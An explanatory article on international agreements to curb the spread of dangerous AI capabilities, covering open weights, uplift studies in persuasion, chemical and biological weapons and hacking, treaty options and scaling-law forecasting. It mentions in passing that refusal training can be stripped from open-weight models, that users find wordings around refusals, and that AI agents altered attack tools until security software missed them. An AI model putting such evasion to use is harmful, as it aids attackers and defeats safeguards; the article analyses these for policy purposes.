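# International agreements to limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

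## What does it mean for a dangerous AI capability to spread?

International agreements to limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities are arrangements by which governments try, or might try, to keep the most harmful abilities of AI models away from people who would do damage with them. These are mainly the abilities to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, develop them first, and others follow within months or years. Most of what governments had agreed by December 2026 was voluntary.

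### How developers make and release a model

The leading AI companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write essays, program, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, while most older AI systems did only one job.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how such a model is made. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run it through a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections. These strengths are the model's weights. There are billions of them, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands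 of specialised chips. People in the field measure its size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used, written as FLOP.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training the same weights further at much lower cost. They show the model examples of good answers in some field, or reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. They alternate between fine-tuning and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They have to test because nobody writes the weights by hand, and researchers still poorly understand how models work internally. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software to make a product. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters to several models, such as GPT-5.

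A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let outsiders use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

Publishing a model's weights removes many of the safeguards that stop users from getting harmful help. Filters on requests and answers, account monitoring and bans on abusive users work only while every request passes through the developer's servers. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights, so a downloaded copy keeps that training. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, reports that anyone who holds the weights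 can often undo it easily. The developer also cannot withdraw a published model if somebody later discovers a dangerous ability.

Open weights also have advantages. A hospital or ministry can run the model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change unexpectedly. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

### Dangerous capability and proliferation

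A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could help someone cause large-scale harm, even if nobody has used it that way yet. Most such abilities are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers fix them or help criminals break in. The danger depends on uplift, which is how much better people can do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. A model that can only repeat a chemistry textbook provides very little uplift, because people could already use the textbook.

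Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, companies, groups or individuals. The word comes from nuclear arms control, where it mainly meant more states getting bombs, because producing the material for a bomb takes the resources of a state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that acquiring the resources to develop a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But copying the trained model's weights costs almost nothing, so a capability can spread to people who could never have built the model. A model can be widely used without its dangerous capabilities proliferating, as long as people use it through a service whose safeguards hold.

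The spread of a dangerous capability to other states is a different problem from its spread to criminals, terrorists or lone individuals, and some developers' safety policies distinguish between the two. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger agreed precautions. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One concerned significant help to individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The other concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states that already employ experts. A model could well cross the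 first threshold without crossing the second, because patient explanation of known methods helps beginners much more than it helps specialists.

### The three problems of 2023

Much of this vocabulary comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes. It argued that frontier models need their own rules for three reasons.

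The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which developers may not know everything a model can do. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Developers can't test every possible task, and users keep finding new abilities after release, for instance by connecting a model to other software.

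The deployment safety problem is that even a developer who knows about a dangerous ability cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. Users find wordings that get around refusals. Whether an output is harmful also often depends on context that the developer never sees, since the same fluent paragraph may be used in a company newsletter or as propaganda.

The proliferation problem is that far more people can afford to run a model than to train one, and its abilities can reach them through publication, imitation or theft. Anderljung and colleagues listed past cases, including StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces that spread immediately because NVIDIA published it. They also listed LLaMA, whose weights users posted online within a week against Meta's terms, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures and took other researchers about two years to reproduce. They added that the cases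 were not necessarily typical and that some were harmless or beneficial.

The problems make each other worse. If dangerous abilities can go unnoticed, a developer may publish a model before anyone knows of a reason to hold it back, and publication cannot be reversed. A rule triggered only by a proven danger may therefore take effect too late, which is probably the paper's most important idea for any later agreement.

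Parts of the paper are out of date. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in 2023 by Anderljung and colleagues, said that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. By 2025, several developers were adding safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The paper's definition of "frontier" has also caused trouble because it is based on the danger a model could pose. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that such a definition would in time include models far behind the state of the art. That departs from ordinary usage, but the level of ability needed to do serious harm does not rise as the state of the art advances, so last year's frontier model can be as dangerous as it ever was.

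The paper proposed national remedies: safety standards, reporting to regulators, and enforcement that might extend to licensing. It acknowledged a focus mostly on the United States. It also grouped "criminals and adversary governments" together as actors beyond regulation. That is reasonable for a national regulator, but an international agreement should treat them separately, because a hostile government can sign an agreement and may want to if its rivals accept the same limits. Criminal gangs don't sign agreements, so agreements reach them only indirectly, through governments that promise to regulate the developers, data centres and laboratories on their own territory.

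### Why one country's rules are not enough

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to halt foreign access to its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It used export controls, which are national rules that require permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, and gave no details of its security concern (Reuters, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*, 2026). The government lifted the restriction on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic has continued to restrict access to Mythos by choice, so that it can monitor requests and block dangerous ones.

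In November the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI tested the hacking ability of Kimi and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated corporate networks, and published the results on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the counts. On a small network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 fell just short. Neither model got through the hardest network. The two models were clearly at a similar level, though there were too few attempts to show which is better. The networks had no human defenders, so the tests are weak evidence about the danger to a well-guarded company. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI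 did not have to get around any safeguards.

American law could restrict whom Anthropic served, but it could not have stopped a company in Beijing from publishing a comparable model five months later, even if the June order had stayed in force. Governments may also have reasons to want such releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Mistral AI, the leading French developer, which presents open weights as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. A government that sees open models as a way to stop depending on American companies is unlikely to give them up because the US government is worried.

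Restrictions by a single company or country can still be useful. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, and defenders with access to the closed models can use that time to find and repair weaknesses. But a single country cannot decide how long the gap lasts.

### Kinds of agreement

Governments that want to act together can choose from several instruments, which differ a good deal in what they can make a state do.

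A **binding treaty** creates duties in international law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, parties must carry out a treaty in good faith and may not use their domestic law to justify breaking it. A treaty on AI could require a state to ban certain training runs or releases, make that ban law for every company in its territory, and admit inspectors. Inspections are a form of verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, the recognised nuclear powers promise not to pass on nuclear weapons, and the other parties promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined this one. It also lets a party leave on three months' notice, a right North Korea invoked in 2003.

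In a **political declaration**, governments state shared aims or promise certain conduct without binding themselves legally. A government that breaks its promise damages its reputation and loses the trust of the others. Declarations can be agreed quickly because they usually don't need a parliament's ratification, and governments will often accept wording that they would refuse in a treaty. The joint statements from the AI summits held since 2023 are political declarations.

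With **coordinated export controls**, governments agree on a common list of sensitive items, and each requires export licences for them under its own law. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, maintain shared lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods, but each state decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Although the arrangement is not a treaty, exporters who ignore the national law face penalties at home. The countries cut off from the goods have usually not agreed to the controls and remain free to make the goods themselves.

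A **technical standard** is a published specification of how to do something, such as how to test a model for hacking ability and how much effort to put into bringing out the most it can do, which is called elicitation. Following a standard is voluntary, and so is running the test it describes, unless a law, contract or treaty requires it. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

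Lastly, two governments can reach an **understanding between themselves**. They can sign a full treaty, but often they settle for parallel statements or a channel for warnings. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. No court could enforce that promise, and it didn't provide for inspections. Such an understanding suits rivals who share one narrow worry, but it doesn't bind any other country.

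These instruments can support one another. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed national rules for the largest training runs, an international agency to monitor them, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an agreement under which states without a certified system of rules could not import advanced AI chips. Domestic law would bind the companies, and the import ban would give governments a reason to join the agreement. Belfield thought this might take years or decades to build.

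## What can AI add to disinformation, weapons and cyberattack?

An attack takes several steps, and failure at one of them can stop it. A model adds little if it speeds up a step most people could manage anyway, but it could matter a great deal if it helps at the step where most people give up. A model's score on a chemistry or hacking exam is therefore poor evidence of danger on its own. To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have the model with a control group of similar people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. They can do this fairly directly for persuasion, but testing a real weapon on people would be unsafe, so weapons research has to rely on written plans and harmless substitutes.

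### Disinformation

A disinformation campaign needs material, accounts to publish it from, an audience's attention, and some change in what that audience believes or does. Language models make the material almost free to produce. Campaigns can also use them to argue with each person individually, which they could rarely afford when they had to pay people to do it.

In the largest test so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and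 models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. A chat with GPT-4o was about 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Ten times more training compute added only about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, and tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. Further training mattered more. The researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies, and with its help a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9. It then matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs would therefore do little to stop persuasive models from spreading.

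The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. This complicates any attempt to ban models that deceive, because a model can persuade without lying, and an honest campaign can use the same ability.

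*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. Much of the advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

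The models also changed behaviour, at least briefly. In one experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with the model gave almost 15 pence more on average than those who had talked with a canvasser.

Most of these effects wore off. The researchers contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

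All these participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, and the conversations in the first comparison with human persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. Outside a study, people can close the chat window. A campaign must also get its accounts past the platforms' checks and compete with everything else its audience reads, including replies from the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than its persuasive effect on each of them. A two-point shift on an agreement scale also does not mean that two per cent of the vote will shift.

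People's own judgement offers little protection, though. How much participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many false claims it had made. Earlier research that the same team cites found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Developers have seen operators try this on real platforms. Anthropic found one operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas. According to Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*, the personas kept consistent characters across platforms and languages, joked when anyone accused them of being bots, and tried to build relationships slowly instead of going viral. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, lists state propaganda institutions among the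 users whose activity the company stopped. But developers can't tell from the requests they receive whether any reader changed their mind. Platforms can close fake accounts within days of finding them, but slow, friendly personas are harder to notice. There is strong evidence that models persuade people in conversation, but still little that AI influence operations have shifted public opinion.

### Chemical and biological weapons

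Someone who wants to cause mass casualties with a chemical or biological weapon must get the materials, produce the agent, deliver it to the victims, and avoid being caught or poisoned. An AI model can supply knowledge for each of these tasks, but it can't provide the materials and can only partly replace practice in a laboratory.

An early warning came in 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug-discovery company described making their software search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It proposed 40,000 in six hours, a figure that MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) still uses to introduce the subject. Some were known nerve agents and others were new, but the software had only predicted that they would be toxic, and nobody made or tested the new ones. A list of candidates is also of little use to an attacker who can't make the poisons that chemists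 have known about for decades. The experiment did show that a small company's ordinary research tool, much more specialised than a chatbot, could be put to harmful use within hours. A rule written for frontier models would not have covered it.

Early studies found little evidence that chatbots add to the threat of biological attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which OpenAI compared people using GPT-4 with people using only the internet. Among 100 participants, the model gave at most a mild improvement, which could have been chance. The research organisation RAND had teams plan biological attacks with and without a language model, and its experts rated the plans about equally viable. Both studies used models from about 2023 and assessed what people wrote, so they are weak evidence about 2026 models or laboratory work.

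Later models help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with models from 2025 were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question on the tests, so the comparison favors the novices. But the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. Nearly 90% of participants said the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty.

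The results in a real laboratory were quite different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone on harmless tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus. Half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

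This result does not rule out some uplift. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, and with so few successes the trial would have missed a real doubling of the odds about two times in three. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. The models of mid-2025 may therefore have helped somewhat, but they did not turn beginners into competent virologists, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

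*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often hindered them with wrong advice. Many readers had instead blamed a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a thing and can't easily write down. In one task, participants had to make a plan on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original count suggested that 56 people in the AI group had passed this step, but only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so their success rate doesn't tell us how everyone would have done with good advice. But the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that models made in the 2025 trial, so the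 trial is now weak reassurance about current models.

The study may also have tested the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology could gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can recognize wrong answers.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of attack planning, which was run at Amazon. Each of 527 non-experts wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. One group used a search engine, another used an unreleased Amazon model, and a third began with the search engine and revised its plans the next day with the model. Experts marked the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers counted uplift as material only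 if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the marking scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then retrained the model and changed its filters, and the researchers found no material uplift when they tested it again. A model could fall short of this threshold and still be of some help. In the chemical scenario, for instance, the model improved the practical side of revised plans by nearly enough to count.

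Developers have been more worried in their assessments, but on weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2025 trials of its Claude 4 models showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. Such trials had involved only about eight to ten people. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with only 20 novices, which compared the company's new model with Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead of a search engine to find out whether releasing the new model would add to existing risk. One person's plan earned about 85% of all the points the Kimi group earned, so the comparison shows little.

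Real misuse is harder to interpret than any trial. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in one of these cases the company blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. People who write grant applications are not novices. But the application isn't evidence that they planned an attack, because some researchers do such work to prepare for natural outbreaks, and a developer that sees only the request can't easily tell the difference.

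In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) argues that AI makes it easier to design a sophisticated biological weapon but doesn't change how hard it is to use one or the reasons not to. He describes biological weapons as easy to make but difficult to deploy, unpredictable, and capable of infecting the attacker. States have built stockpiles, yet Lewis counts only two uses, in a salad bar and a subway car.

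His history leaves out the 2001 attacks in which somebody posted anthrax to American newsrooms and senators, killing five people. The 1995 Tokyo subway attack used the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind it, had also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. That failure counts against the claim that biological weapons are easy to make. But Amazon's trial gives some support to the point about use. For biological plans written with the model's help, the lowest of the expert panels' average estimates were a 7% chance of delivering the weapon and a less than 3% chance of causing the intended 100 casualties.

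The closest thing to a reply came from SecureBio in October, when Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people confuse two kinds of skill. Beginners can learn basic laboratory technique in weeks, as thousands of school students do, while the judgment to solve a new problem takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. Their argument is about making a weapon and mostly doesn't address Lewis's argument about using one. A disease that passes from person to person would take less effort to deliver, but it would also be harder to control. The difficulty of controlling it should deter a government or a movement with people of its own to protect. It wouldn't deter someone who wanted to kill indiscriminately, and such people are the main reason to worry about proliferation beyond states.

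Defending against a new disease is slow. Even for COVID-19, almost eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first authorisation of a thoroughly tested vaccine. Chemical weapons injure people within minutes or hours, so protection depends mainly on controlling the ingredients and treating victims quickly.

### Cyberattack

Hackers do nearly all their work on computers, so a model can carry out the steps itself instead of just advising a person. An attacker must find a weakness in software, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it), get into the network, move through it to something valuable, and avoid notice long enough to steal or damage it. Sometimes a stolen password replaces the first two steps.

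Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Anthropic gave the model first to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. British testers at AISI confirmed in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it was a step up from earlier models, above all in attacks with many stages. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. However, the security firm Truesec's *Mythos* points out that the network had no active defenders, which was also a limit of AISI's later test of Kimi.

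Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives different answers for finding flaws and for exploiting them. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

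The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so some of the increase may come from people searching more. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already run other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos was better at showing which ones were real and serious. That saves skilled attackers and defenders a lot of time.

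How much attackers gain from AI depends on what they could already do. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that the leading intelligence services have probably had similar abilities for years, and that Anthropic's Mythos mainly makes them cheaper. An unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos found more flaws than earlier models did, even with weaker instructions. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still had to direct such models and check their work. Together, these accounts suggest that such models help a moderately skilled criminal more than a major state. Attackers also no longer need Anthropic's permission to use a model this capable, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well as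 Mythos 5.

For hacking, there is also evidence from real attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. A year later Anthropic described a group, which it linked to Russian state espionage, that had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Whenever security software recognised the group's tools, AI agents altered them until it no longer did. This removes much of the time defenders used to gain by learning to recognise a tool.

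Criminals have done similar things with AI. Anthropic found several operators it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, an intruder used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberScoop, a trade publication, also reported that Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for exploits. All of these hackers used Anthropic's ordinary models rather than a Mythos-class one, so keeping the strongest model from them would not have prevented the attacks.

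AI-assisted attacks did real damage in these cases, but we can't tell how much of it AI caused. We can't compare what the same criminals would have done without Claude, and ShinyHunters had stolen data on a large scale before. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, and it has a commercial interest in appearing powerful and vigilant. Even so, the evidence is stronger than for weapons, where nobody has documented an attack that depended on a model's help.

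Defenders can use the same models. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. A software maker can often write a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but the fix protects only those who install it. Hospitals or factories with old equipment may take months to install it, or may never do so. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like Mythos's became widely available, organisations would have to install fixes much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

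The table compares the domains as they stood in December 2026.

| Domain | Strength of the evidence | What still stands in an attacker's way | Speed of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Strong for persuasion in paid studies, weak for effects on public opinion | Reaching people and keeping their attention; most of the effect fades within months | Days to close a fake account after finding it; labels on AI messages do little |
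| Chemical weapons | Thin; no material uplift in the one large trial of written plans | Materials, production and delivery | Minutes or hours to treat victims, so most protection has to come beforehand |
| Biological weapons | Strong for work on a computer; small and uncertain uplift in the laboratory, with models from 2025 | Materials, expert judgment, delivery and the danger to the attacker's own side | Many months for a new vaccine |
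| Cyberattack | Strong; tests and real attacks agree, though nobody knows how much of the damage AI caused | Alert defenders, and the need for people to choose targets and check the work | Days to write a repair, but months or years until everyone installs it |

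## Why do developers not know a model's abilities in advance?

When developers start training a frontier model, they can forecast quite accurately how well the finished model will predict text. They are much less able to forecast whether it could break into a company's network or help a beginner through a laboratory procedure. They discover some of these abilities by testing the model after training, but the tests miss others.

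### What training rewards

Pre-training trains a model only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a slightly higher probability. Nobody gives the algorithm a list of abilities to produce. The model improves at arithmetic because some texts contain sums, and at spotting software flaws because some contain faulty code and an explanation of the fault. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that pre-training doesn't explicitly include the tasks that people later give the model, and that probably nobody knows the full range of tasks it can do.

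Fine-tuning is more deliberate, because the developer chooses which answers to reward. But it also affects abilities the developer did not target. For example, a model trained to repair unfamiliar programs gets better at understanding them, which attackers also need to do.

### Predicting the average error

Researchers call the model's error its loss. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is 0.69 if the model gave that answer a 50% chance, 0.11 if it gave 90%, and zero if it was certain. The average loss over a large sample of text falls very regularly as models grow, so a developer can train several small models and extend the line to a much larger one. These regularities are called scaling laws. The simplest form, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a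 Mirage?*, use as an illustration, is

L(N) = (N/c)^α

Here L is the average loss, N is the number of weights, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Researchers estimate both constants from models they have already trained. If α were −0.1, for example, doubling the number of weights would reduce the loss by about 7%, and multiplying it by ten would reduce the loss by about 21%.

This version leaves out the amount of training data and computing power, which fuller versions include. It also implies that the loss of a large enough model would fall almost to zero, which can't happen with real text because nobody can always guess the next word. The main problem for predicting dangerous capabilities, though, is that L is an average. If one token in a million came from expert discussions of software exploits, a model could go from hopeless to excellent on those tokens and its average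 loss would hardly change. The choice of data also matters. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same computing power on different data can perform differently on the same task.

Testing a new method on a small model only partly shows how it will work on a large one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites AI developers' experience that many ideas work well in small experiments but poorly in large ones. Several of the most important improvements in training methods also differ in how much they help small and large models.

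### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until the version with 13 billion weights, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

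Experts could also misjudge why a model had failed. In one test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the cause might be the model's architecture or its training objective. But Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later did better than guessing without the major change of architecture GPT-3's developers had suggested.

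Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each of L tokens right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^L. For a five-digit sum, a model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, that rises to 33%, and at 95%, to 77%. Accuracy on single digits may have improved steadily, but a researcher who gives no partial credit sees almost no progress and then a steep rise.

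They tested this explanation in several ways. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. When the researchers rescored the answers of one family of models, LaMDA, to account for the models' confidence in each answer, the jumps disappeared. They also gave the GPT-3 models more arithmetic problems and found that even the small ones did better than chance. The earlier tests had too few problems to detect a low success rate.

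Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models while the scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that the improvement in loss did not show at what model size the scores would start to rise.

For dangerous capabilities, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because an attacker who completes most of an intrusion but fails at the last step does not get the data. British testers set Mythos Preview a simulated attack with 32 steps. Assuming for simplicity that each step in such an attack is equally hard and independent of the others, a model that completes each step 90% of the time would finish the attack about 3% of the time. At 96% per step it would finish 27% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. Small gains in reliability can therefore make a model much more dangerous. A developer could foresee this jump only if it knew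 what the steps were and had measured them separately.

Some jumps remain even when researchers use smoother scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that certain abilities appeared only after a model's loss fell below a particular level, whichever kind of score they used. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models learned addition in training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. The results fell into two clusters, one better and one worse, even on a continuous score. If large models behave similarly, a developer could repeat the same training recipe and get different abilities, so the best possible forecast would be a probability. It is far from certain that they do, since frontier training runs are too expensive to repeat just to find out.

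*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues probably explain most of the early examples, but their explanation doesn't let developers predict when a model will complete a whole dangerous task.

### What researchers can forecast now

More recent work mostly measures how often forecasts for particular tasks succeed, without using the word "emergence". *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance worsened with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to forecast, or showed no trend.

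Small changes in the set-up could change the result. On one test of common sense, the scores of one research team's models improved steadily, while those of another team's models rose and fell. The teams used different model designs and question formats, and one offered fewer answer choices. These were fairly small research models, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may solve some of the problems they found.

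Some newer methods work better. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports accurate forecasts for versions of two Llama 2 models, based on training compute and the amount of text supplied with each question. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a separate neural network trained to forecast a model's accuracy on tasks from its accuracy so far in training and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. It also worked on tasks and model families that were not in its training data.

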